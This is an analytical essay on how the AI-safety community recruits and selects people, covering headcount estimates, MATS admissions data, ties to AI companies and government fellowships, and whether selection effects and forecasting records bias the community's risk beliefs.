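| Visiting fellows, 2009 | Gets things done | Passion for reducing existential risk | Seriously aspires to rationality |
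| Friendly AI team, 2012 | Maths at olympiad-medal level | Deep commitment to reducing AI risk | Trustworthy, altruistic, hard-working, unusually rational |
| MATS, 2026 | Research experience, usually postgraduate, or a background suited to AI governance | Strong motivation for a career in AI safety research | Knows the field as well as someone who has taken an introductory course |
| Anthropic Fellows, 2026 | Python, clear thinking, progress on ambiguous problems | Enthusiasm for reducing catastrophic AI risks | No PhD, publications or machine-learning experience necessary |

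Concern about the risk is the only criterion common to all four. The MATS and Anthropic programmes no longer ask for altruism or exceptional rationality, and both accept people from other quantitative fields. These lists describe ideals, though, and the real standard may be higher or lower. For its summer 2025 round, MATS required no previous experience of AI safety. *Applying to MATS* encourages people who don't meet every criterion to apply, and says several past fellows had not expected to get in.

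MATS also thinks it is good that "some very capable people" rule themselves out. But it asks applicants to think about what they want from the programme, which is kinder and probably more useful than asking whether they are geniuses. Applicants to its technical track who pass the first stage take MATS's standardised tests of research taste and programming skills. These tests let people without contacts show what they can do, although scores for research taste depend more on the marker's own preferences than scores for programming do.

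Employers filling operations and management jobs rely more on contacts. In *AI safety is maturing. Is its generalist talent pipeline?*, nearly all of the small group of employers said or implied that they hired most often through personal connections. AI has probably strengthened this habit, because a well-written application no longer shows that the applicant can think clearly. One organisation did hire a senior professional with no background in AI safety, who learned enough within weeks and greatly improved its work. A reader doubted that many people could learn so quickly without a lot of mentoring.

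Open competitions can be gruelling. *New talent is coming to AI safety. What happens next?* mentions one job that attracted 670 applications, and a candidate who went through eight stages over eight months for a role managing a small team. Each extra stage can remove unsuitable people but also loses some good ones. If every stage wrongly rejected 10% of the suitable candidates, independently of the others, only 43% would pass all eight.

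Long hiring processes and the unpaid projects that many applicants take on to prove themselves also favour people who can afford to wait. A public health worker with more than 20 years' experience said that several people in the field had described former government employees as too rigid for it. Such accounts probably overstate how badly outsiders fare, because most of the experienced professionals in the follow-up got in touch after reading the first article, which described these problems.

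Employers have some reason to distrust an impressive CV. One found that candidates with strong operational backgrounds did surprisingly badly in work trials, while someone with a less obvious background excelled. A short, paid trial of the actual work would be fairer to outsiders than questions about which conferences they had attended, provided it tested the skills the job required. One candidate took a test that focused on different skills from those in the job description.

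## Staffing records: how many people, from where, in which jobs

Employers' published hiring criteria matter only if they affect who ends up doing the work, and checking that requires staffing records. For AI safety, even the most basic figure, the number of people in the field, is a rough estimate.

### Counting the workforce

In *What happened to the only 400 people work in AI safety*, the person behind the main headcount estimates that the field had about 600 technical and 500 non-technical full-time-equivalent workers in 2025. Two people who each spend half their time on AI safety count as one. The counter used web searches and an AI research tool to list 70 technical and 45 non-technical organisations and research groups, then visited their websites and estimated how many people at each worked on AI safety.

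The lists overcount some groups and undercount others. The non-technical list counts 25 people at a Cambridge centre where, according to one of its researchers, perhaps a quarter of the work concerns the governance of advanced AI. The technical list includes Apart Research twice, once with 10 people and once with 40. But the lists include few Chinese institutes and miss academics who do safety research without calling it that. The lists' compiler suspects that academic work has grown faster than new effective-altruist organisations. If so, the true total could be much higher.

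The growth figures are even less reliable. The estimates show a fivefold increase in non-technical staff, from 100 in 2022 to 500 in 2025, but about 290 of the 2025 staff work at organisations that already existed in 2022. Those organisations may have nearly tripled in size, but more likely the 2022 estimate left some of them out. The estimated doubling of technical staff, from 300 to 600, is probably more reliable.

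Nearly four-fifths of the technical workers work at organisations or research groups that started in 2021 or later. About 85 technical workers, or one in seven, are at Anthropic, Google DeepMind or OpenAI. Government bodies in Britain, the European Union and the United States employ about 135 of the people on the two lists.

Nobody seems to have repeated the count in 2026. Olson (2026), in *Anthropic, OpenAI Talk Safety. Headcounts Don’t*, estimated that the people working on safety might fit on a single transatlantic flight, which would mean a few hundred. If the number of technical staff kept growing at 21% a year, the rate that fits the earlier data, it would have reached about 725 by September 2026. By comparison, OpenAI's total staff grew from about 300 in 2021 to about 3,000 in 2025.

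### Have the filters weakened, or has the label widened?

Conference papers show much faster growth. The table covers papers accepted at three leading machine-learning conferences, NeurIPS, ICML and ICLR. The 2026 figures leave out NeurIPS.

| Year | Safety papers | All accepted papers | Safety share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2019 | 9 | 2,701 | 0.3% |
| 2022 | 48 | 4,998 | 1.0% |
| 2023 | 101 | 6,619 | 1.5% |
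| 2024 | 370 | 8,905 | 4.2% |
| 2025 | 744 | 12,249 | 6.1% |
| 2026 | 999 | 11,979 | 8.3% |

Between 2022 and 2025, the number of safety papers rose about fifteenfold while the estimated technical workforce only doubled, so people outside the organisations on the headcount lists must have written many of the new papers. In 2019, five of the nine safety papers had a detectable tie to an AI-safety organisation, training programme or funder. In 2026, about 150 of 954 did, or 16%. The number of papers without such a tie rose from four to about 800. Some of these probably had ties that the search missed, because it used a fixed list of names and checked only the first page and the start of the acknowledgements.

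This looks like a weakening of the old filters, since researchers can now publish on safety without ever having joined the community, but that depends on what counts as safety. A language model sorted all the papers by title and abstract, using the same instructions for every year, so the definition didn't loosen. But it was broad from the start, and more ordinary AI research now fits it. Just over half of the safety papers concern alignment training, resistance to adversarial inputs, red-teaming (attacking a system to find its weaknesses) or safeguards. A company selling a chatbot needs all of these, even if nobody there worries about extinction.

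Only 3% of the papers are on topics closer to the community's original concerns, namely scheming and deception, agent foundations (the theory of how rational agents behave), control of possibly hostile AI, and deliberately misaligned test models. This figure understates such work, because much of it appears in blog posts, preprints and workshop papers. Even so, most of the growth seems to come from researchers who work on problems the community also cares about, but who may not share its reasons. The filters matter less for who does safety research in this broad sense, but they still affect who gets into the specialised organisations.

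### Getting into a training programme

Formal entry requirements are now quite low. Most of the programmes in Larkin's *AI Research & AI Safety Programs Map* (2026) say that applicants need neither a PhD nor previous machine-learning publications. Competition has replaced credentials as the main obstacle. Completed applications to MATS rose from 878 in its seventh round to 2,210 in its tenth, according to MATS's *How has the applicant pool changed across cohorts?* The next table breaks down the tenth round, in summer 2026, by stage, using figures from MATS's *How many applicants made it to each stage?*, which removes duplicate applications.

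| Stage | People | Share of previous stage |
|---|---|---|
| Applied | 2,203 | – |
| Passed the first screening | 1,991 | 90% |
| Reached review by mentors | 804 | 40% |
| Ranked by at least one mentor or team | 189 | 24% |
| Received an offer | 126 | 67% |

Overall, 5.7% of applicants received an offer. The rate was 6.4% for people interested in experimental research and 3.8% for those interested in policy and strategy, though applicants could choose more than one track.

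MATS (2026) provides some evidence on how well these stages identify good researchers. Scores on CodeSignal, a standard programming test, predicted who got in but had almost no correlation with mentors' later ratings of the same people. All the application data combined explained between 8% and 34% of the variation in those ratings, depending on the round.

Despite these results, the programming test may have been useful for keeping out people who couldn't program well enough. Only people who got in received ratings, and if most of them had scored well on the test, it could hardly distinguish between them. A reference from someone at an AI-safety organisation was more strongly associated with selection than any other type of reference, yet it added little to predictions of performance once the analysis included other information. If this result holds up, the preference for insiders' recommendations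 shuts out some newcomers for little benefit.

MATS is one of many technical research fellowships, which together expect to produce 2,000 to 2,500 graduates in 2026, roughly twice as many people as the whole field employed in 2025. At 21% annual growth, the technical organisations on the headcount list would add only about 125 jobs a year, or one for every 16 to 20 graduates. The real odds are better because people leave jobs, some fellows attend several programmes, and others go on to universities or to companies outside the list. Still, a larger intake of fellows doesn't mean that employers have become less selective.

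### What happens to the alumni

MATS reports that 80% of its alumni who finished before 2025 work on AI safety or security, more than 200 of them at organisations such as Anthropic, Google DeepMind, OpenAI and the UK's AI Security Institute. About 10% have co-founded an organisation in the field.

In an earlier survey, from 2024, MATS received answers from 72 alumni, 46% of those who had attended its first four programmes. Among respondents, 40% had a bachelor's degree as their highest qualification, 40% a master's and 20% a PhD. About half had a job or internship in alignment or control, and another 29% did alignment research independently. Only one worked on making AI more capable, though two more reported such work after the analysis had closed.

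Alumni who have left the field have less reason to answer. If none of the people who didn't respond worked on alignment, the share of alumni working on it would fall from 78% to 36%. The true figure is very probably closer to 78%, because MATS has also been looking up where its alumni work, and most of that information is public.

People described as working on AI safety can also be in precarious positions. Among fellows who stayed on in spring 2024 for an extension after the main programme, MATS found that 61% were working full-time on AI safety within five months. Only 6% had jobs at technical safety organisations, while 33% were doing independent research, 22% were studying for a PhD, and 17% had not found employment.

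It is hard to tell how much of the alumni's success the programme caused. In the 2024 survey, 30% said they would have taken part without any stipend, so many were strongly committed before they arrived. When MATS asked in a 2025 survey what had helped, the most common answer was better research or technical skills (32 mentions), but a stronger CV (30), professional connections (24) and a mentor's reference (21) were also common. The 63 people on the summer 2026 waiting list would make a good comparison group, because mentors had considered all of them good enough to rank. If most of them are also working in AI safety a few years from now, the programme will have made less difference than its placement rate suggests.

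### What employers say is scarce

Employers still report shortages despite the large number of applicants. In 2024, Rethink Priorities surveyed 25 people at the Meta Coordination Forum, a meeting of leaders from organisations that build the effective altruism community. They rated how valuable it would be to recruit people with various skills over the next five years. Leadership and strategy came first, at 6.8 out of 7, and philosophical training last, at 3.0. Management, government experience and media skills also scored well. Among personal traits, respondents rated good judgement, altruism and honesty above analytical intelligence.

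The question was about recruiting, so these leaders may have given philosophy a low score because a movement that Oxford philosophers helped to found already has enough philosophers. They may still think philosophy is important.

Respondents also valued, on average, hiring their first choice for a senior job at about $455,000 more than hiring their second, and $1.45 million more than hiring nobody. By these figures, even the second choice would be worth about $1 million, so rejecting every candidate in the hope of a better one could be an expensive mistake. But respondents had half an hour for the whole survey and several found it rushed, so the amounts are little more than guesses. The survey also concerned effective altruism as a whole, and the organisers had chosen attendees partly for their expertise in branding and funding.

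Later evidence specific to AI safety is consistent with this. 80,000 Hours' *Survey results* (2025) draws on answers from 38 leaders of AI-safety organisations, who had most trouble finding chiefs of staff, people with policy experience, Mandarin speakers and European citizens who knew the field. 80,000 Hours' *The most overlooked roles in AI safety* (2026) adds research managers, founders, communicators and executives who have run teams of 30 or more. It suggests the shortage exists partly because people who care about AI safety generally want to be researchers. This is plausible because the field recruited through university groups and research fellowships, which bring in young people with research ambitions and few people with management experience.

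In late 2025, MATS interviewed 23 hiring managers, research leads and funders, and found that the shortage of senior staff also keeps juniors out. A senior researcher can supervise only a few people well. If each can manage four, a field with 100 of them has room for 400 juniors, even if thousands apply. Organisations respond by hiring people who need little supervision. Because a bad hire would use up scarce supervision time, they rely more on recommendations from researchers they know than on credentials, interviews or even publications. BlueDot's *We asked 10+ AI safety orgs about their hiring needs* also reports demand for people who can work independently from the start and who care deeply about AI risk.

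AI may make this worse. Managers told MATS that senior engineers get much more out of AI coding tools than juniors, who often accept badly designed code. Organisations expected to need fewer people for junior technical work within two to five years. If they hire fewer juniors, fewer people will gain the experience to become the senior supervisors the field lacks.

### From the early networks to the AI companies

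The early networks also supplied money and staff to companies that build AI. The investor Peter Thiel funded the Singularity Summit, an annual conference held by Yudkowsky's institute. According to LittleSis, a database of connections between powerful people, Demis Hassabis met Thiel there and won his backing for DeepMind. According to Business Insider's retelling of a New York Times report, Hassabis approached Thiel at a party at Thiel's home, using a point about chess that he had spent a year preparing. Thiel met him and his co-founders the next day and later invested about $2.25 million. The two accounts are compatible if the party took place around the time of the conference.

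Hagey writes in *How Peter Thiel’s Relationship With Eliezer Yudkowsky Launched the AI Revolution* (2025) that Yudkowsky inspired one of DeepMind's co-founders and helped connect the company with Thiel. This evidence doesn't fully support the title. The network provided an introduction and early money, but founders who prepared so carefully might well have found another investor. The network's vocabulary has lasted. Axios' *AI's architects say the next era of human history is here* (2026) reports that Hassabis, who is handing over day-to-day control of DeepMind, says humanity is "in the foothills of the singularity".

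Anthropic has closer ties to effective altruism. *Anthropic is not being consistently candid* lists many of them. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, was the 43rd person to sign the Giving What We Can pledge. While he and Paul Christiano were advising Open Philanthropy, they shared a house with Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the charity evaluator GiveWell. Many early and senior employees identified as effective altruists or had worked for the movement's organisations. The head of the Centre for Effective Altruism sat on a trust that can exercise significant control over the company.

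Transformer's *Anthropic employees say they’ll give away billions. Where will it go?* reports that the company's leaders have since distanced themselves somewhat from the movement, but that all seven co-founders have pledged to give away 80% of their wealth. At the valuation the article used, the pledges would come to about $37.8 billion, nearly ten times what Coefficient Giving has ever donated. So people the movement influenced could soon give far more than its present main funder, and some of that money may pay for AI-safety jobs.

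These ties concern founders and early staff, so they are little evidence about the employees who joined as the company grew. They also worry people inside the safety community. *Anthropic's leading researchers acted as moderate* complains that prominent members recommended the company to engineers and allied billionaires invested in it, and that it then turned towards commercial and military customers. On that view, the community's filters helped recruit staff for a company that speeds up the technology the community's members fear. Anthropic's defenders could reply that such a company would exist anyway, and that it is better to have worried people working there.

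### Fellows in government

The Horizon Institute for Public Service, a US nonprofit, trains people in technology policy and helps place them in government offices and think tanks. Politico investigated its funding in 2023. According to the Daily Caller News Foundation's summary of that story, Open Philanthropy was paying the salaries of more than a dozen AI fellows through Horizon, and the fellows were shifting policymakers' attention to existential risk. In 2025, the Washington Examiner's *Effective Altruism-linked nonprofit placed fellows in key government offices, secured influence* repeated the complaint, describing a "small army of fellows" who sometimes worked on policies that mattered to effective altruists, such as limits on chip exports to China.

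Horizon's supporters say it fills a gap that government hiring leaves. Chronicle of Philanthropy's *Can a Nonprofit Help Lawmakers Understand A.I.?* (2023) describes lawmakers struggling to keep up with the technology they are supposed to regulate. Founders Pledge's *Horizon Institute for Public Service*, which recommends Horizon to donors, adds that the government hires slowly and pays technical experts much less than companies do. It credits Horizon with more than 50 placements.

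Effective altruists also say that they had prepared for these questions when few others had. Politico quoted the computer scientist Suresh Venkatasubramanian asking what claims of catastrophe were based on and how likely they were to come true. A commenter on *Politico article on Open Phil, Horizon fellowship and EA* answered that effective altruists had written about that at enormous length. This reply is fair on catastrophic risk but weaker on AI policy in general, which the AI Now Institute and the Ada Lovelace Institute had been working on since 2017 and 2018 respectively. Money also affects who is prepared. Among the conference papers counted above, 120 credit Open Philanthropy for funding, and 10 credit the next most common philanthropic funder.

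The influence the fellowships bought depends on what the fellows believe. In *Horizon Institute for Public Service is not x-risk-pilled*, a member of the safety community complains that most of Horizon's people don't focus on existential risk and that some work against efforts to reduce it, which is almost the opposite of Politico's complaint. Others told this critic that their experience with a minority of Horizon's people had been different. A reply in *Samin's Shortform* points out that Horizon never claimed to be an existential-risk organisation, and that some of its fellows hold such views while others don't. If so, the fellowships look less like a coordinated campaign than Politico's story suggested. The shortage of expertise explains why government offices wanted the fellows, though lawmakers could still reasonably object to one donor with strong views on AI paying for so many of them.

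## Does selection bias what the community believes?

Members of the AI-safety community sometimes answer critics by saying that they haven't engaged with the arguments, and some critics plainly haven't. But the economist Philip Trammell has argued that selection alone can lead to most people who study the subject closely sharing the community's view, whether or not it is true. Such agreement may therefore be less significant than it seems. *But Have They Engaged With The Arguments?* (Noosphere89, 2025) quotes the core of Trammell's essay on LessWrong.

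### How selection can produce agreement

In Trammell's account, people who come across an unusual claim hear a first round of arguments and lose interest if these seem weak. Those who find them convincing stay, raise objections and hear the replies. How convincing an argument seems depends on its real strength plus some random error, so some people stay even when the case is weak. After a few rounds, most of the people still listening are those who found the early arguments convincing.

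Some made-up figures show how large the effect can be. Suppose 1,000 people hear the case that AI could cause human extinction, and 100 of them find it plausible. Most of those 100 study it further, but very few of the other 900 do. Suppose also that studying the case changes nobody's mind.

| First reaction | Heard the case | Studied it |
|---|---|---|
| Found it plausible | 100 | 80 |
| Did not | 900 | 18 |
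| Share who agree | 10% | 82% |

The odds of agreement start at 1 to 9. People who found the case plausible are 40 times as likely to study it (80% versus 2%), so by the odds rule from the first section, the odds of agreement among those who study it are 40 to 9.

The final share who agree would look similar even if studying the case did change minds. If studying converted half of the 18 doubters, 91% of the people who had studied the case would agree with it. If studying instead put off a quarter of the 80 sympathisers, 61% would still agree. A newcomer who sees that most well-informed people agree therefore learns little about the quality of the arguments, and would learn much more from seeing whether the 18 doubters changed their minds.

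Trammell found the effect more disturbing when the case is a long chain of steps that each seem plausible. If there are ten steps, and each person has an independent 80% chance of accepting each one, only about 11% of people will accept all ten. But the doubters object to different steps, and 80% of people accept any given step. Believers can then truthfully say that most people disagree with each sceptic's objection, even though nearly nine in ten reject the conclusion. Nuño Sempere, a forecaster who has taken part in rationalist programmes, has heard committed members make a similar point. They say that newcomers all have their own reasons for rejecting the case, so members have to persuade them one at a time.

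*Why EAs are skeptical about AI Safety* provides some direct evidence that people drop out early. It draws on interviews with 22 effective altruists who doubted the existential risk from artificial general intelligence or thought the movement overrated it. Some had well-reasoned objections. Others relied on arguments that the interviewer thought had already been refuted, but they had never seen the refutations and had stopped thinking about the subject. The interviews don't show whether reading the refutations would have persuaded them.

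If a movement's early stages put people off, fewer people will also be around to object to its later claims, as 1a3orn points out in a passage Noosphere89 quotes. Email scammers benefit in the same way from an implausible first message, since only the gullible reply. The effect doesn't require any intent to deceive. Yudkowsky's forbidding page for would-be seed AI programmers may have had this effect, if it repelled some readers who could have found mistakes in his other work.

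Raemon, a LessWrong user, gave a better reason for believing in the danger from AI than the number of people who believe in it. Raemon distrusted the arguments at first because they were complicated, and clever people can make a complicated argument for something false. But over about four years, Raemon read the critics' replies, including Hanson's, and thought they failed to address the main points. Noosphere89 accepted this as evidence but thought it could only be weak, because selection effects are so strong. The evidence also depends on the critics having worked hard enough to make their best case.

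### Are the arguments selected too?

Sempere argues that a small, intelligent community has spent a lot of time producing arguments that AI is dangerous, while no community has spent as much time looking for arguments that it isn't. Someone who hears the case and puts the risk at one in a million has little reason to spend years as a dissident in the field, and will probably do something else. If there are ten equally good arguments on each side, but researchers have found nine for danger and three against, even a fair reader will see three times as many arguments for danger as against it.

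Sempere quotes a colleague from his forecasting group who compares this to religious apologetics. Christianity has many more full-time defenders than full-time opponents, so its published case can look stronger than it is. The colleague admits that people defending evolution against creationism had similarly well-stocked websites and were right. Sempere himself put the chance of an AI catastrophe at around 10%, which is still alarming, and mainly criticized estimates of 70% or more within our lifetimes.

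Rob Bensinger, who worked on research communications at MIRI, replied that every widespread claim is subject to some selection. He thought people should usually respond by spending a little more time looking for counterarguments, and that they could still become confident if the arguments were strong enough. He added that people had been arguing about AI risk for decades, so any one-sided effort was by then adding a thousandth argument rather than a tenth.

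He also thought that many of the incentives encouraged people to play down the danger of AI. Machine-learning researchers far outnumber people who work on existential risk, and they have financial and social reasons to call their own field safe. MIRI's founders came to fear AI even though their friends and donors were optimistic about technology. According to Bensinger, Peter Thiel, the institute's first big donor, stopped supporting it within a few years because he found it too gloomy.

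Sempere replied that MIRI paid Bensinger to communicate its research, but there was no "Machine Intelligence Skepticism Institute" to pay someone to show that he was wrong. Bensinger pointed to a post where he had argued against extreme pessimism, and another participant answered that one post counted for little compared with everything MIRI had published about the danger. Bensinger replied that the volume of arguments can't show bias, because an organisation that had honestly found a danger would also write about it a lot.

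Bensinger is right about volume, but his remedy of looking for counterarguments works only if someone has developed them. He conceded that sceptics had put in shallower effort, and compared it to what people come up with for an office debate or a popular editorial. AI companies have far more money than AI-safety charities, but spend most of it on building AI. Much of Sempere's point therefore still holds.

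Still, some of the criticism comes from inside the community. Katja Grace, whose organisation AI Impacts has received money from effective altruist funders, told Scientific American that she had written one of the best pieces on the counterarguments to AI driving humanity extinct. Such funding evidently doesn't rule out criticism, though it may favour critics who share most of the funders' assumptions.

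The philosophical paper *Echo Chambers and Epistemic Bubbles* distinguishes epistemic bubbles, in which people don't hear opposing views, from echo chambers, in which people have learned to distrust anyone who holds them. Exposure to evidence can burst a bubble, but it may reinforce an echo chamber. Bensinger's advice would be enough for a bubble. Sempere described something a little closer to an echo chamber among his own acquaintances, who seemed to expect him to accept that Nate Soares had refuted one way of estimating AI risk, rather than to give both views some weight. Bensinger agreed that "debunked" would be too strong a word for what Soares had done. The two argued about this at length on the movement's own forum, which suggests that the community as a whole is fairly open to criticism, even if some of its social circles are not.

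### Estimates from people who stayed

In February 2026, the organisers of the Summit on Existential Security, a meeting for leaders in existential risk and AI safety, surveyed its attendees. They published the answers of the 59 respondents who consented. The median estimate of the chance of human extinction or permanent human disempowerment before 2100 was 25%, and the mean was 34%. Answers ranged from 5% to 95%, and nine people gave 70% or more.

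By comparison, the median in Grace and colleagues' 2023 survey of AI researchers was 5%. But that survey covered only AI, while the summit's question covered every possible cause. Some attendees also didn't think disempowerment would necessarily be bad, and one put the chance of extinction itself below 10%.

Trammell's argument also applies to the summit figure, because the respondents had stayed in the field and were then chosen by the organisers. One critic complained that the organisers invite people partly because they share certain ideas, give them memos by prominent members, and then report that the field's leaders agree. An organiser replied that many attendees had probably answered before reading the memos. The organisers acknowledge that their sample leans towards people who already consider these risks important. Even so, respondents on average leaned slightly towards devoting less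 of the field's resources to the risk of takeover by misaligned AI, and strongly towards devoting more to preventing people from seizing power with AI's help.

### Do the two sides persuade each other?

If Trammell's argument is right, sceptics who were made to study the whole case would mostly remain sceptics. The 2022 Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament came closer to testing this than any survey of members could. Its 169 participants were either specialists in the risks concerned or superforecasters, people with an excellent record of short-term predictions. *The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk* (2023) describes how participants made forecasts alone, then discussed them with people of their own type, and finally debated them in mixed groups. Large disagreements about AI remained at the end. However, one participant later wrote that only about a third of their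 group had joined in the discussion, so some of the sceptics may have heard few of the arguments.

In a smaller but much more intensive follow-up in April and May 2023, 11 people who were worried about AI and 11 who were not spent eight weeks reading, writing and talking to each other (Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues, *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk*). The worried group were specialists recommended by Open Philanthropy's staff and other effective altruists. Nine of the 11 sceptics were superforecasters. The table shows each group's median answers.

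| | Concerned | Sceptics |
|---|---|---|
| Hours spent on the project | 31 | 80 |
| Chance of existential catastrophe from AI by 2100, at the start | 25% | 0.10% |
| The same, at the end | 20% | 0.12% |
| Chance of AI that outperforms people at nearly all economically relevant thinking by 2100 | 88% | 90% |
| Year when AI replaces humans as the main force shaping the future | 2045 | 2450 |
| Chance of severe harm from AI within 1,000 years | 40% | 30% |

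The concerned group's estimate began at 250 times the sceptics' and ended at about 170 times. Persuasion may not explain even this small convergence, because many participants did not attribute their changes to arguments they heard during the project. Rosenberg and colleagues had also picked people with extreme views, and extreme answers tend to become a little less extreme when people answer again.

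Members of the community therefore can't attribute this disagreement to a lack of engagement by the sceptics, who spent a median of 80 hours on the subject. Each side could also summarise the other's arguments well. But the sceptics were chosen for their scepticism, and at least the superforecasters among them had apparently been through the earlier tournament without becoming worried, so a random group might have changed their views more. At the Harvard event described earlier, people new to the arguments did become more concerned. Coppock (2016), in *Positive, Small, Homogeneous, and Durable*, likewise found across 20 survey experiments on political questions that information shifted people's views slightly in its direction, whatever they had believed before. Studying the arguments therefore seems to change some people's views, though it may well change most people's only a little.

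Rosenberg and colleagues also found that the concerned group put more weight on theoretical arguments with several steps, while the sceptics wanted to see dangerous behaviour in real systems. A commenter on the results thought this misdescribed the concerned group, whose own summary began by saying that many things must go right for humanity to survive. If catastrophe requires ten independent events that are each 80% likely, its probability is 11%, but if survival requires ten such events, the probability of catastrophe is 89%. Much of the disagreement is about which description is closer to the truth, and neither side can settle that by showing that the other has fewer well-informed supporters.

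Question wording also complicates all such comparisons. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* cites an extreme case in which college graduates' estimates of existential risk from AI differed by nearly six orders of magnitude, depending on how researchers asked. Estimates were much lower when the question gave the odds of some rare events as examples. Superforecasters are presumably more used to thinking about small probabilities, so part of the gap between 0.12% and 20% could reflect how people use numbers. That probably doesn't explain the whole gap, because the two groups' forecasts of when AI would take over from humans also differed by about 400 years.

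### Who was right about the speed of progress?

Nobody can yet check a forecast for 2100, but some of the tournament's shorter-term forecasts have resolved. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* scores the first 38 of 172 questions. The table shows the probability each group gave to the AI outcomes that occurred.

| Outcome | Superforecasters | Specialists |
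|---|---|---|
| Score reached on MATH (competition mathematics) | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score reached on MMLU (exam questions in many subjects) | 7.2% | 25% |
| Score reached on QuALITY (understanding of long texts) | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-medal performance at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |

The specialists and the superforecasters both underestimated progress, and the superforecasters underestimated it by more on all four questions. But the specialists may just have been more optimistic about technology in general. They were less accurate than the superforecasters about green hydrogen, which stayed more expensive than either group expected, and about machines that capture carbon dioxide from the air, which captured much less than either group expected. Over all 38 questions, the two groups were about equally accurate, and neither beat a simple extrapolation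 of existing trends.

More recent forecasts show a similar pattern for AI. *AI wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (Todd, October 2026) compared 18 months of progress with various groups' predictions. Superforecasters and the general public had underestimated progress most. AI experts had underestimated it less, and company leaders had been slightly too optimistic. In a December 2024 survey of more than 1,000 AI researchers, the median respondent expected AI to solve a famous open problem in mathematics, such as one of the Millennium Prize problems, in about 2054. OpenAI published an AI-generated solution to one in September 2026.

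Todd, who co-founded 80,000 Hours, belongs to the community that these results reflect well on, but he also reports his own forecasting errors. He predicted that AI would score 32% on FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, by the end of 2026, but it had reached 94% by September. He gave AI a 7% chance of solving such a famous problem by the end of 2027. He also notes that most forecasters correctly expected no large effects on economic output or employment by now.

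Forecasters have not always underestimated AI progress. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* reports on a survey in which the median forecast for FrontierMath was 40% and the result was 40.7%. The median was also close on most of the other tests, except a cybersecurity test, on which AI did 20 percentage points better than expected. Some insiders overestimated the pace. In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) estimated that measurable progress ran at about 65% of the pace in their own scenario, AI 2027, and they later raised this estimate to about 75%. They were still more accurate than most outsiders, who expected much less progress.

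People who took rapid AI progress seriously, including many in the AI-safety community, were closer to the truth about its speed than most people who dismissed it, but this doesn't show that they are right about the danger. The chance of catastrophe by 2100 is the chance that very capable AI arrives by then, multiplied by the chance that it causes a catastrophe if it does. The sceptics in Rosenberg and colleagues' project already gave powerful AI a 90% chance of arriving by 2100. If they raised this to 100% and changed nothing else, their estimate of the chance of catastrophe would rise from 0.12% to 0.13%.

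The speed of AI progress may still matter indirectly. The sceptics didn't expect AI to replace humans as the main force in the world until 2450, and they spread their 30% chance of severe harm over 1,000 years. If they had expected that transition this century, they would presumably have placed some of that risk in this century too. A tenth of it would be 3%, or 25 times their estimate of an existential catastrophe, though the 30% also covers less extreme outcomes. Faster progress also leaves less time to make AI safe. But if very capable systems arrived and showed no sign of dangerous behaviour, the concerned group would have reason to lower its estimate.

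Accuracy on short-term questions doesn't yet help to choose between the two sides. In the 2022 tournament, the Forecasting Research Institute found almost no correlation between participants' accuracy and their estimates of long-term risk. Opinions remain far apart despite the rapid progress of recent years. The Institute's *Automating Catastrophic Risk Forecasts* (2026) gives experts' estimates of an AI-related catastrophe as 0.3% by 2030 and 2% by 2050. Harford's *The problem with P(doom)* (2026) reports that Evan Hubinger, a senior safety researcher at Anthropic, puts the chance that AI kills everyone at over 10%. According to the Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI*, the experts' question concerned the deaths of more than a tenth of the world's population. That outcome is less extreme than Hubinger's, so the real disagreement is larger than the percentages suggest.

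### Do the communities share a harmful ideology?

The AI ethicist Timnit Gebru and the philosopher Émile Torres make a broader charge than bias. They group transhumanism, extropianism, singularitarianism, cosmism, rationalism, effective altruism and longtermism under the acronym TESCREAL. (Cosmism means nearly the same as extropianism, which includes hopes of settling space and creating new kinds of minds.) Torres, a former longtermist, calls this set of ideas "profoundly dangerous". Torres describes it as a secular religion that promises a paradise built by technology, and argues that believers may feel justified in neglecting or harming people alive today to bring it about.

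Brennan accepts part of this in *The “TESCREAL” Bungle*, a reply in the magazine *Asterisk*. Yudkowsky wants to halt AI research and the investor Marc Andreessen thinks that delaying it causes deaths, but both assume that human minds aren't special, that the future will soon become very strange, and that humanity's descendants should spread to the stars. The acronym helps outsiders notice assumptions that people in these circles rarely state. Brennan mainly objects that Torres treats anyone who holds one of the acronym's beliefs as holding all of them, although effective altruists often worry about AI without accepting transhumanism.

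The communities do share a history, but they can still disagree a good deal, and the membership surveys support Brennan's objection. Libertarians, for example, are about four times as common among LessWrong users as among effective altruists.

Brennan also finds little evidence of the harm. Torres relies heavily on thought experiments, such as whether a tiny reduction in the risk of extinction could outweigh many certain deaths. Moral philosophers often discuss repugnant cases like this, and most effective altruists refuse to act on the extreme conclusions. 80,000 Hours advises against harmful jobs, and large funders divide their money between people alive today and future generations. Brennan says that effective altruists universally condemned Bankman-Fried's fraud, and that every large movement contains some people who do evil things. That is a reasonable defence against the claim that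 the ideology demands such acts, but a movement can condemn a fraud and still have made it easier, for example by admiring people who take large risks to raise money for the movement.

Brennan thinks the real dispute is about facts: people who expect AI to cause extinction within 30 years worry about AI, and people who don't expect that worry more about climate change. This is slightly overstated, because two people can agree that the risk is 1% and still disagree about how much present welfare to give up to reduce it. Their answers will depend heavily on how much they value future generations. Torres's worry about ends and means is fair in that situation, but it isn't evidence for or against the 1% estimate.

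### Where a belief came from and whether it is true

None of these explanations settles whether AI is dangerous. Someone may fear AI because they read *Harry Potter and the Methods of Rationality* at 16 and later joined a university group, but their belief could still be true. A researcher who dismisses the danger because their career depends on AI may also be right. These explanations matter most to people who can't assess the arguments themselves and have to decide whom to trust. For them, the agreement of 80 people who liked an idea from the start should count for much less than 80 independent judgements.

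People who change their minds after studying the arguments are more informative, particularly if they had something to lose by changing. Bengio had a career to defend when he became worried, and MIRI's founders gave up the project they had set up their institute to pursue. Ng sought out people who feared extinction, but they didn't convince him. A few famous cases can't settle the matter, partly because a conversion attracts more attention than an unchanged opinion.

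Researchers could test this better by recruiting people at random, paying them to study both sides for several weeks, and counting how many moved towards each side. They would also have to pay capable sceptics to spend as long on their case as the AI-safety community has spent on its own. Otherwise, participants would be comparing arguments that professionals had refined for 20 years with arguments that sceptics had put together in their spare time.
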